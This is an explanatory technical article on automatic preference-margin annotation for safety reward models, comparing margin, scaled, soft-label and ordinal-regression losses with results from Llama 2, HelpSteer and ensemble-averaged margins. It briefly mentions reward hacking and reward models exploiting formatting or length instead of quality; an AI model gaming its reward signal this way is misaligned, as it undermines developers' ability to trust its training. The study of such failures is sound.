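# Automatic preference margin annotation for safety datasets: methods, costs and trade-offs

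## Preference pairs, reward models and margins

Before releasing a chatbot, developers usually train it towards responses that people judge to be better. This training uses preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. A preference margin is a number that measures how much better the chosen response is. A safety margin measures only how much safer it is. Human raters can supply margins along with their choices. Automatic margin annotation computes them instead, for example by averaging the scores of several trained models or by prompting a large language model for a judgment.

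Developers collect preference pairs because comparing two answers is easier than grading each one, and the comparisons tend to be more reliable than scores on an absolute scale. But "chosen" is a relative label. Both responses in a safety pair may be harmful, with the chosen one only less so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a deep learning textbook, lists several possible sources of rejected responses, including an earlier version of the same model and a generator built to misbehave, and notes that the choice of source determines which distinctions a model can learn from the data. If all the rejected responses are flagrantly dangerous, the model gets little training in telling a slightly risky answer from a safe one.

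### From pairs to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs to give any response a single score. Developers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of the last token into one number (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The reward model scores each response in a pair separately, together with the prompt. The reward gap is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one.

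Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, to relate these gaps to people's choices. It assigns each item i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). If each strength pᵢ is the exponential of a reward rᵢ, this probability becomes σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. A reward gap of 0 then corresponds to a 50% chance that a rater prefers the chosen response, a gap of 1 to 73%, and a gap of 3 to 95%.

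Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, on average over the dataset,

loss = −log σ(reward gap).

This amounts to logistic regression on score differences, which has two consequences for margins. First, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so a score of 4 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another response to the same prompt. Second, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens but never reaches zero, so each pair keeps pushing its two scores further apart, even if only slightly. The other pairs and the end of training limit this widening. Lambert reports that developers commonly pass over the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

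### What the scores are for

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting away from its starting version. A program can often check answers to mathematics or coding problems and supply the reward. This isn't possible for open-ended requests, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) still uses preference reward models for them. It pairs these models with Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used algorithm that samples several responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the group's mean.

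Best-of-n does not change the language model. The system samples n responses, scores them and returns the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. In reinforcement learning the spacing can matter too, because training balances differences in reward against the drift penalty. A margin that widened the gaps between scores without reordering any responses would have no effect on best-of-n, but it might still change a model trained by reinforcement learning.

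Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. It starts from the fact that the reinforcement learning problem, with a drift penalty of strength β, has an exact solution. The ideal model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

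reward = β log(new probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. The remaining reward gap consists entirely of the language model's own probabilities, and DPO puts it into the Bradley-Terry loss. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) subtracts a margin from this implicit gap, as one would with a reward model.

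### What a binary label leaves out

Suppose a user asks how to produce a toxic gas from household cleaning products. In one preference pair, the chosen response declines and warns against mixing cleaners, and the rejected response gives working instructions. In another pair, both responses decline, but the chosen one is courteous and the rejected one lectures the user about their character.

The dataset stores the two pairs in the same form. If the reward gap is 1 in both, each contributes a loss of 0.313 and produces gradients of the same size on its scores. However, a reward model that ranks the instructions above the refusal fails at its main purpose, while one that prefers the lecture only misjudges tone. A safety margin would be large for the pair with the instructions and close to zero for the two refusals. A general preference margin for the two refusals could reasonably be somewhat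 above zero, since tone matters to some extent.

*LEGEND* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with three responses. A dataset may record that one response is less harmful than each of two others, but not how those two compare. *From Approximation to Emergence* has a similar case, in which a rater prefers a cautious answer to a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The label does not show how much the rater valued caution or brevity.

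Binary labels carry some information about preference strength when there are many judgments of the same pair, or of very similar pairs. If 95% of raters pick the same response, the average Bradley-Terry loss for that pair is lowest at a score gap of about 2.9. If only 55% do, it is lowest at a gap of 0.2. But the standard procedure collects only one label per pair. Agreement is also a poor measure of how much better a response is. Nearly all raters might find the courteous refusal a little better than the lecture, and the loss would then push the scores of those two responses as far apart as those of the refusal and the gas instructions.

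### The margin loss

The margin loss, which Meta's researchers introduced with their Llama 2 models, puts the missing number straight into the formula:

loss = −log σ(reward gap − m).

Here m is the preference margin. In Lambert's example, raters mark responses from 1 to 5, and a pair marked 5 and 2 gets a margin of 3. Subtracting the margin shifts the loss curve sideways, so a pair with a reward gap of 4 and a margin of 3 has the same loss as a pair with a reward gap of 1 and no margin. Others have used graded labels to reweight the loss or to soften the label.

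The effect is easiest to see at a fixed reward gap of 1. The gradient in the table is the slope of the loss with respect to the reward gap. Its size, σ(m − reward gap), is always between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the pair pushes its two scores apart at that point in training.

| Margin m | Loss at a gap of 1 | Size of the gradient at a gap of 1 | Gap at which the gradient falls to 0.269 |
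|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 4 |

When the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one and there is no margin, the pair's effect on training is about a quarter of full strength. With a margin of 1, training treats the same pair as a tie. With a margin of 3, training treats the pair as though the chosen response had scored two points lower than the rejected one, and the effect is more than three times as strong as with no margin. For the toxic gas request, a margin of 3 on the pair with the instructions and 0 on the two refusals would concentrate the reward model's learning on the difference between refusing and helping.

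The scores keep separating after their gap reaches the margin m, because the gradient there is still 0.5. A margin of zero gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which also pushes the scores apart. The reward model therefore still learns to favour the courteous refusal, though less strongly than it learns to reject the gas instructions.

The margin m also has no natural scale. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that practitioners pick margin sizes by hand, without explaining how a rater's "slightly better" or "significantly better" relates to a difference in reward, and must tune them again whenever the set of levels changes. This is a real problem because a margin of 3 is drastic for a reward model whose gaps are typically below 1 but mild for one whose gaps run to 10. Chittepu and colleagues criticize leaving the margin out or giving every pair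 the same one, because both ignore how much preferences differ in strength. An automatic method has to get the relative sizes right across pairs, and someone still has to choose the overall scale.

### When the margin is wrong

A margin strengthens the effect of a label even when the label is unreliable. Suppose two responses are so similar that raters split six to four. Without a margin, the average loss over those raters is lowest at a reward gap of about 0.4, which reproduces the 60% majority. With a margin of 3 on every label, the minimum moves to a gap of about 2.3, which would normally correspond to 91% agreement. To produce this larger gap, the reward model must find some feature of the text that distinguishes the responses, and that feature may have nothing to do with safety.

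A margin makes a mislabelled pair more harmful. Suppose the reward model correctly scores a refusal one point above a set of dangerous instructions, but the rater marked the instructions as preferred by mistake. The recorded reward gap is then −1. The plain loss pushes the scores in the wrong direction with a gradient of 0.731, and a margin of 3 raises that to 0.982, almost the maximum of 1.

Suspect preference labels are common in some datasets. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that searches for probable labelling errors, over several public datasets. It flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public human-preference dataset, and 1.4% in the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures are estimates, and many of the flagged samples in HH-RLHF are probably close calls rather than errors, but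 a large margin does damage in either case. Pan and colleagues also argue that reward models trained on noisy data tend to memorise the errors, and that later training amplifies them.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested which wrong labels do the most harm by training reward models on HH-RLHF with "chosen" and "rejected" swapped on 30% of the pairs. Most of the reward signal survived when the swaps fell on the clearest pairs, those with the widest reward gaps, but swaps on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller of Wu's two models, swaps on clear pairs reversed 23% of the preferences and swaps on close pairs reversed 40%. Wu used no margins, so it is an inference that a wrong margin would add to this harm. The inference is still worrying, because raters are most likely to err on close pairs, and an automatic method has the least information there.

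Reward-model developers may also miss the damage because they mostly watch accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response scores higher. In Wu's smaller model, randomly swapping about 16% of labels halved the average reward gap, yet accuracy stayed above 61% even with 30% swapped. As the labels got worse, the scores correlated more strongly with response length. Wu then used the corrupted reward models for best-of-n selection with up to 64 candidate responses. With half the labels swapped, the selected responses were no better than random picks, although the model's scores for them kept rising with n.

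### Why automate the label

The main reasons to automate margin annotation are cost and time. Lambert describes buying preference data as a process involving vendor contracts, long instruction documents, calibration rounds and weekly deliveries, with raters in sought-after specialities booked weeks ahead. Many teams new to the field avoid this process by using feedback from AI models or reward models trained by others. Margins add to the work because raters must judge how much better a response is as well as which one is better. Most existing public datasets also lack margins, and adding them by hand would mean revisiting every pair.

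Raters also disagree with one another. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference labels are not ground truth in the way answers to mathematics problems are, because two reasonable people may differ and a rater may reward length or confidence instead of quality. It is harder for raters to agree on how much better a response is than on which one is better. Chittepu and colleagues note that annotators who agree on the better response may still give inconsistent scores, because each person uses the scale differently. Even a single rater's judgment can be unreliable. In an experiment by Wu, participants chose between two responses and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Most did not notice, and many defended it. Feng and colleagues give cost and the subjectivity of raters as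 their reasons for automating margins in safety data.

Annotating safety data also exposes raters to disturbing material. To judge how much worse one response is than another, raters must read both, and the rejected response may be a description of abuse or a plan for violence. A finer scale requires closer reading. Automation avoids most of this exposure but introduces its own errors. Pan and colleagues count language models used as judges among the sources of noisy labels, because hallucinations and gaps in ability cause systematic mistakes. A flaw in an automatic annotator can recur on every similar pair in the dataset, whereas a tired rater's mistakes are scattered.

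## What graded human labels add to a reward model

Automatic margins replace judgments that people could make, so their value depends on how much a reward model gains from human margins. Most of the published evidence comes from two companies. Meta trained reward models with human margins for its Llama 2 chatbots in 2023 and removed the margins a year later. Nvidia publicly released graded human labels and compared several ways of training on them.

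### Four levels in Llama 2

In *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta's annotators wrote a prompt, read two responses from different versions of the chatbot and picked the better one. They also rated the chosen response "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure", with no option for a plain tie. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It used separate guidelines and trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

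The researchers turned the levels into margins in two ways. From the strongest level to the weakest, the small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the large margins were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Near-ties had a margin of 0 in both versions, so they kept the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows the helpfulness reward model's accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs, in percent.

| Margins in training | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | Average |
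|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

Human margins raised average accuracy by about half a point. Accuracy rose most on the clearest pairs, by 1.3 points with small margins and 1.6 with large ones. On near-ties, large margins did slightly worse than no margins, perhaps because the strongly labelled pairs then dominated training.

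These differences are small. Meta held out 1,000 pairs from each batch for testing, so the helpfulness test set has at most 14,000 pairs. At that size, an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 0.4 points. Testing all three models on the same pairs makes the comparison more precise than that, but Touvron and colleagues report no error bars or repeated runs, and the 0.2-point loss on near-ties could easily be noise.

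Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the most distinct responses matters most for the finished chatbot. By that standard, the large margins were useful because they removed about one in thirteen of the reward model's errors on "significantly better" pairs. But such pairs became rarer as the chatbot improved, because annotators more often compared two good responses. The share of near-ties rose sharply from batch to batch.

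Margins also made the reward model's scores more extreme and clustered them around two peaks, and the large margins made this split more pronounced. Touvron and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning algorithms can be sensitive to this kind of shift. They do not report whether a chatbot trained against the margin-based reward model was better or worse than one trained without margins.

### Safety pairs

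The comparison above covers only the helpfulness reward model. For safety, Touvron and colleagues report the finished reward model's accuracy at each preference level, but give no figures for a version without margins. On held-out safety pairs, the model agreed with the annotator 94.3% of the time for "significantly better", 76.3% for "better", 65.7% for "slightly better" and 55.3% for near-ties. The average was 64.5%, so most of the test pairs must have come from the two weakest levels.

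Annotators also marked whether each response in a safety pair was safe. In 18% of the pairs, only the preferred response was safe. Both responses were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%. Meta left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, because it assumed that people would also prefer the safer response.

The reward model ordered 94.3% of the safe-against-unsafe pairs correctly, but only 56.9% of the pairs with two safe responses and 59.9% of those with two unsafe ones. The low accuracy on two safe responses matters less, because a safety margin for such a pair would usually be near zero. With two unsafe responses, one may be a vague insult and the other a usable plan for violence, and a safe/unsafe label does not distinguish them. Over a third of Meta's safety pairs had two unsafe responses, and graded labels could add more information for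 these than for any other pairs in the safety data.

Meta also used the safe/unsafe labels directly, adding a loss term that trained the reward model to tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Average accuracy on safety pairs rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but the share of unsafe responses that the model caught at a fixed score threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. Pairwise accuracy barely reflects this improvement because it depends only on which response scores higher. Most of the evidence on margins also relies on pairwise accuracy, so it has the same limitation.

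### Why Meta dropped the margin

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta kept the Llama 2 training objective for its next reward model but removed the margin, citing "diminishing improvements after data scaling". It gives no figures. A plausible explanation is that a large dataset contains many similar pairs, so how often annotators prefer one kind of response to another already gives some indication of how strong the preference is.

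Meta still had annotators choose among four levels of preference, with the weakest now called "marginally better". It then used only pairs marked "significantly better" or "better" to train the reward model and to train the chatbot with DPO. This filter uses the graded labels to give each pair either full weight or none. A margin would then have added little, because every remaining pair would have had a margin of 2 or 3 under the large-margin scheme. For some prompts, annotators also improved the chosen response by editing it, which gave a ranking of three responses with the edited one on top.

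So Llama 3 is evidence against the margin loss at Meta's scale, but not against asking annotators how much better one response is than another. A developer who can always order more data can discard the near-ties, but someone working with a few thousand public safety pairs may prefer to keep them and give them less influence. Lambert writes that most developers reduce graded labels to chosen and rejected, and that the use of preference strength "has not converged as a standard practice".

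### Margin, scaled and soft-label losses

There are at least two alternatives to subtracting a margin. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, introduced the scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the strength of the preference:

scaled loss = −m log σ(reward gap).

Here m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". This has the same effect as showing the reward model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once.

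Soft labels turn the level into a probability p that the chosen response really is the better one:

soft-label loss = −p log σ(reward gap) − (1 − p) log σ(−reward gap).

Afsharrad and colleagues trace this method to Apple's 2024 report on its language models. They give example values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four levels, from strongest to weakest.

If the rater gives the strongest level to the earlier toxic gas example, where a refusal was chosen over working instructions, the margin and scaled losses use m = 3 and the soft-label loss uses p = 0.95. At a reward gap of 1, the plain loss is 0.313, the margin loss 2.127, the scaled loss 0.940 and the soft-label loss 0.363. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart. A negative number means the loss pulls them together.

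| Loss | Reward gap −1 (wrong order) | Reward gap 1 | Reward gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.018 |
| Margin, m = 3 | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.269 |
| Scaled, m = 3 | 2.193 | 0.807 | 0.054 |
| Soft label, p = 0.95 | 0.681 | 0.219 | −0.032 |

The margin and scaled losses push about equally hard at a gap of 1 but differ on either side of it. When the reward model scores the instructions above the refusal, the scaled loss corrects it more than twice as hard as the margin loss, whose push can never exceed 1. Once the refusal is far ahead, the scaled loss nearly stops pushing, while the margin loss keeps widening the gap. Wang and colleagues see this continued widening as a fault, arguing that a high loss on a correctly ordered pair may lead the model away from correct predictions. But the margin loss never pushes such a pair in the wrong direction, so any harm would have to come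 from weight changes that affect other pairs.

With soft labels, the loss is lowest at a particular gap between the two scores, which is 2.9 for p = 0.95 and 1.1 for p = 0.75, the value for "slightly better". This prevents the scores of two similar responses from drifting far apart. The drawback is that p describes how sure people are of the choice, not how much better the response is.

The scaled loss is also less sensitive than the margin loss to the overall size of m. Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels any constant factor in the loss, so tripling every m would change little. In the margin loss, tripling every m would require much wider gaps between rewards. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a dataset scored by GPT-4 instead of human raters, trained a reward model on several datasets at once, with margins equal to the difference between two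 responses' scores. The datasets used different scales, which risked making training unstable, so the margins had to be rescaled to between 0 and 1. The scaled loss still depends on the ratios between values of m, and nothing in the data establishes that "much better" should have exactly three times the weight of "slightly better".

Mistakes at the strongest level push the reward model further in the wrong direction under the scaled loss. If the rater accidentally marks the instructions as "much better" when the model scores the refusal one point higher, the push is 2.193, compared with 0.982 under the margin loss. Wang and colleagues still expect the scaled loss to withstand annotation errors better, because people make most of their mistakes on slight preferences, which it weights least. That assumption is reasonable for human raters, but it would not fit an automatic annotator that is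 sometimes confidently wrong.

### Nvidia's comparison

Wang and colleagues compared the losses using previously unreleased graded comparisons. Nvidia had collected these alongside the ratings in HelpSteer2, its public dataset of prompts and responses. Three to five people judged each pair. Under the guidelines, raters were to choose "much better" when, for example, only one answer was correct, and "slightly better" for minor differences in clarity or matters of taste. The researchers averaged the three closest judgments and dropped pairs on which the raters disagreed widely or showed no overall preference, leaving 7,118 pairs.

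The reward models were trained from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs. Its safety category checks whether a reward model prefers refusing an unsafe request to complying with it. Scores are percentages.

| Loss | Overall | Safety | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 90.5 | 80.3 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 94.6 | 78.5 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.2 | 83.5 | 96.0 |

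Compared with the plain loss, the margin loss scored 4.1 points higher on safety, 3.1 lower on reasoning and 1.8 lower on hard chat, and the overall scores were the same. The safety gain is larger than any gain in Meta's ablation. But it cannot come from learning how much worse a dangerous answer is than a refusal, because Nvidia had excluded unsafe prompts and responses from HelpSteer2.

Much of the gain also disappeared when training started from a better model. In a second round, the researchers began with a reward model they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings, which scored 93.0 overall and 94.6 on safety. After further training, the overall scores were 92.7 with the plain loss, 93.0 with the margin loss and 93.7 with the scaled loss, and the safety scores were 93.7, 94.0 and 94.3. Only the scaled loss improved the overall score, and all three lowered the safety score.

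For each loss, Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates, tested four saved versions of each model and reported the one with the best RewardBench score. The comparison is fair because every loss went through the same selection, but a lead of about one point after that much selection is weak evidence. Removing the pairs on which raters disagreed widely mattered about as much as the choice of loss. When the researchers put those pairs back, the best model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7.

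The choice of loss made even less difference to finished chatbots. Wang and colleagues trained language models with DPO versions of all three losses and tested them on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. The plain version scored 52.8, the margin version 52.6 and the scaled version 52.9, each with a confidence interval of about three points either way.

HelpSteer2 can also be used to test margins calculated by subtracting one rating from another, since Nvidia's annotators rated the helpfulness of each response separately. The difference between two ratings correlated strongly with the direct comparison, at 0.90. But when two responses had the same rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, a preference that subtraction misses. A reward model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.9 with subtracted ratings and 93.7 with direct comparisons. Any automatic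 method that grades responses one at a time on a coarse scale could lose information in the same way.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to 40,476 pairs and adopted the scaled loss based on the earlier result. It also replaced RewardBench with RM-Bench, because the best models were scoring above 95% on RewardBench and some of its chosen and rejected answers differed in formatting, which a reward model could exploit. In RM-Bench, rejected responses can differ from the chosen ones by as little as one wrong word. On its safety category, the paper's two best conventional reward models scored 90.4% and 94.1%, while a model trained on the older and much smaller HelpSteer2 scored 93.8%. More graded pairs did not bring a clear safety gain, though the new data again excluded unsafe prompts.

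Another weakness of human levels, seen in the larger dataset, is that they varied by contractor. Annotators from Scale AI mostly gave firm verdicts, so their labels clustered around "better" in each direction, while those from Translated gave hedged verdicts that clustered around a tie. The contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier, so the responses differed less. Either way, the scaled loss gives more weight to data from whichever group uses stronger labels.

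### Learning where one level ends and the next begins

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses all depend on hand-picked numbers for each preference level. Ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, learns the equivalent numbers from the data. Afsharrad and colleagues apply it to reward models by placing thresholds along the range of possible reward gaps. HelpSteer's scale needs six thresholds, three on each side of zero, which divide the range into seven intervals, one for a tie and one for each level of preference in either direction.

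The reward gap does not fix the label, because raters are inconsistent. It makes some levels more probable than others:

P(level) = σ(upper threshold − reward gap) − σ(lower threshold − reward gap).

Suppose the thresholds above zero are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a pair has a reward gap of 2. The formula gives a probability of 27% for "much better", 35% for "better", 20% for "slightly better" and 11% for a tie. The remaining 8% or so is the probability that a rater prefers the other response. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to maximize the probability of the levels raters gave.

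With these thresholds, the loss for a "slightly better" pair is lowest at a reward gap of 1, halfway between 0.5 and 1.5. If the gap grows to 4, the loss rises from 1.4 to 3.1, and training pulls the scores back together. The margin and scaled losses never do this, because a "slightly better" label only weakens their push to separate the scores, whereas in ordinal regression it also keeps the scores close.

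Developers using this method no longer need to pick a number for each level, but they must still tune the strength of a penalty on large thresholds by hand. Without the penalty, if every pair already falls in the right stretch, doubling all the scores and thresholds lowers the loss, and so does doubling them again. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that training then has no finite solution, and they observed thresholds that kept growing. The best penalty strength ranged from 0.1 to 5 depending on the base model and dataset.

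The researchers trained reward models from three smaller language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. The table gives RewardBench safety scores in percent for the best version of ordinal regression, which assumes that the thresholds are symmetric around zero.

| Training data and base model | Margin loss | Scaled loss | Soft labels | Ordinal regression |
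|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 88.5 | 85.3 | 68.9 | 89.7 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 73.8 | 82.4 | 56.9 | 70.8 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 85.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 | 76.1 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 78.0 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 80.8 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 70.0 | 68.7 | 65.3 | 69.5 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 64.3 | 72.3 | 64.2 | 75.3 |
| Average | 76.7 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 77.0 |

Each of the four losses comes first at least once, and the averages for the margin loss, the scaled loss and ordinal regression are nearly identical. Ordinal regression does better on RM-Bench, where it had the highest safety score in five of the six settings and averaged 82.2%, compared with 77.7% for the margin loss. Across all RewardBench categories, it led in three of the six settings and tied for last in the one with Zephyr and HelpSteer2. Afsharrad and colleagues claim that ordinal regression leads the other methods by 2%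 to 5% on average, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the choice of base model often mattered more than the choice of loss.

The table also has no column for the plain loss, so it ranks ways of using levels without showing what the levels add. Afsharrad and colleagues compared graded labels with the plain loss only for Llama trained on HelpSteer2. The model trained with the plain loss misordered 433 RewardBench pairs, and the one trained with ordinal regression misordered 282, or 35% fewer. This is the most favourable result for graded labels in any of these studies. It may somewhat overstate their benefit, because the standard recipe here used eight passes over the data, and Wang and colleagues had found that Bradley-Terry models overfit HelpSteer2 after one pass.

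Afsharrad and colleagues put more emphasis on the size of the errors. When the plain model scored the wrong response higher, the gap averaged 3.8 points, compared with 0.5 for ordinal regression. These numbers are hard to compare because the penalty on thresholds keeps all of the ordinal model's scores within a narrow range, while the plain model's scores can spread freely. The plain model's gaps were therefore probably larger when it ranked the responses correctly, too.

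### Wrong levels and wrong directions

Human labels contain mistakes, and automatic ones will too. Afsharrad and colleagues tested how much mistakes matter by corrupting 25% to 100% of the HelpSteer2 labels before training Llama with ordinal regression. In one version, they moved each corrupted label up or down one level with equal probability. In the other, they replaced it with a label drawn at random from the whole scale. The table shows RewardBench scores in percent.

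| Labels corrupted | One-level shift, average | One-level shift, safety | Random label, average | Random label, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 89.7 | 84.3 | 89.7 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 89.2 | 80.4 | 88.5 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 89.5 | 75.7 | 87.8 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 85.0 | 72.2 | 74.3 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 85.3 | 53.2 | 48.0 |

Shifting labels by one level did little harm even when it affected the whole dataset, although the safety score fell by about four points. Random labels eventually reduced the reward model's performance to close to chance. The safety score stayed high for longer than the average score and was still 87.8% with half the labels random.

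The difference probably arises because random labels can reverse a preference, while a one-level shift can at most turn a slight preference into a tie. A random label reverses the preference three times in seven, so corrupting half the labels reversed about 21% of the preferences. This is encouraging for automatic margins on datasets where people have already chosen the better response, since the annotator only has to estimate the strength of the preference, and an error of one level does little harm. But another explanation fits equally well, which is that the levels contribute little to begin with, so corrupting them has little effect. The test did not include a run on plain chosen and rejected labels, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

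The test also doesn't capture raters who consistently overstate or understate their preferences, a common human failing. Afsharrad and colleagues present the shifts as a model of such raters, but upward and downward shifts were equally likely, so the errors largely cancelled out. A rater or program that always exaggerates would produce a different pattern.

The table also gives a rough idea of chance variation. The average score was 80.8% with three quarters of the labels shifted and 84.6% with all of them shifted. More corruption should not improve the score, so differences of up to four points between single runs may be due to chance. Many of the differences between loss functions are smaller than that.

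### Reading a level from a reward gap

A reward model trained with ordinal regression also predicts how strong a human preference will be, because each reward gap falls into one of seven ranges, one for each preference level. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, Afsharrad and colleagues' model predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. It had reached 60.2% and 95.7% on its HelpSteer2 training pairs, so much of that accuracy did not carry over to new pairs. In the text of their paper, they give more prominence to figures of about 55% and 85%, which come from HelpSteer3 validation data.

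Wang and colleagues found that about 22% of all HelpSteer2 pairs are ties and another 33% are slight preferences. A rule that always answered "tie" would therefore be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. Ordinal regression beats this rule, but not by much on exact levels.

Reward models trained with the other losses did not beat it. Afsharrad and colleagues took finished models, left their scores unchanged and fitted the best thresholds they could find. The model trained with the margin loss then predicted the exact level for 16.1% of the test pairs and came within one level for 48.7%. The figures were 10.9% and 37.1% for the scaled-loss model, and 12.9% and 47.8% for the soft-label model. All three were trained on graded labels, yet the size of their reward gaps on new pairs poorly predicted how strongly people preferred one response. An automatic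 method that takes its margins from the reward gaps of models trained only on chosen and rejected labels has even less information about preference strength.

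## Averaging the scores of ten reward models

A single reward model's gap on a pair depends partly on random details of training, such as the order of the data. To average out these effects, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean reward gap of ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF as the margin. The method needs only the dataset's existing chosen and rejected labels, not human judgments of preference strength.

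### Ten gaps and their mean

The researchers, most of them at Fudan University, held out a tenth of HH-RLHF's roughly 170,000 pairs for validation. All ten reward models started from the same language model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and learned from the same training pairs. Only the order of the pairs differed. If d₁ to d₁₀ are the ten reward gaps for one pair, then

mean = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₀) / 10

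spread = √( [(d₁ − mean)² + … + (d₁₀ − mean)²] / 10 ).

The mean is negative when the models, on average, score the rejected response higher. The researchers give three examples.

| Request | Researchers' verdict on the label | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | Incorrect | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Ambiguous | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Strong preference | 9.16 | 0.99 |

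Both responses about the running routine just ask what the user has in mind, so neither is much better than the other. For the home address, the chosen response refuses and the rejected one gives an address.

The pair with the least clear preference has the smallest spread of the three, so the spread alone is a poor measure of doubt. The same pattern holds across the training set. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the pairs by mean and divided them into 20 groups, the spread was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. Dividing the mean by the spread gives a better measure, which is about −7.8 for the study tips, 0.01 for the running routine and 9.3 for the home address. The models' scores therefore consistently contradict the first label and support the third, but are mixed on the second.

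The researchers calculated the margin from the mean alone and used the spread only for analysis. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* describes the scores they released from all ten models, for 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs. Other developers can use these scores to try other ways of calculating the margin without training ten models themselves.

### Testing the means

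About 25% of the training pairs had a negative mean, even though the models had trained on those labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that many labels are wrong. That is plausible for HH-RLHF, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers only about 63% of the time.

As a check, the researchers had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, sorted the pairs by mean, and measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label in each group of 500. Agreement was 16.4% in the group with the lowest means, 54.4% near zero and 95.6% in the group with the highest. Reversing every label in the lowest group would have matched GPT-4 far better than keeping them. The lowest and highest groups each contain only about 3% of the validation pairs, so agreement for most of the dataset lies between these figures.

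This is good evidence that the mean can detect wrong labels. It is weaker evidence that the mean measures how much better one response is, because GPT-4 only labeled which response was better, and judges can all choose the same response even when it is only slightly better. It also doesn't show whether the means match people's graded judgments.

The researchers also divided the training set into ten equal parts by mean and trained a new reward model on each part alone. The two parts with the lowest means produced models that did worse than guessing on the validation set. The next two produced models with about 50% accuracy, and the remaining six produced much better ones. The part with the highest means did not produce the best model.

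The way the test selects pairs partly explains the poor result for the lowest two parts. A pair gets a low mean when its label contradicts patterns in the rest of the data, so a model trained only on such pairs learns those patterns in reverse. This would happen whether the labels were mistakes or the sincere views of a minority of raters.

### Flipping and softening labels

Wang, Zheng and colleagues tried several ways of using the means. When they flipped the labels in the two lowest parts and retrained, validation accuracy improved considerably, so these pairs contain useful information about preferences even if their labels are reversed. Soft labels also reduced the harm from the lowest part.

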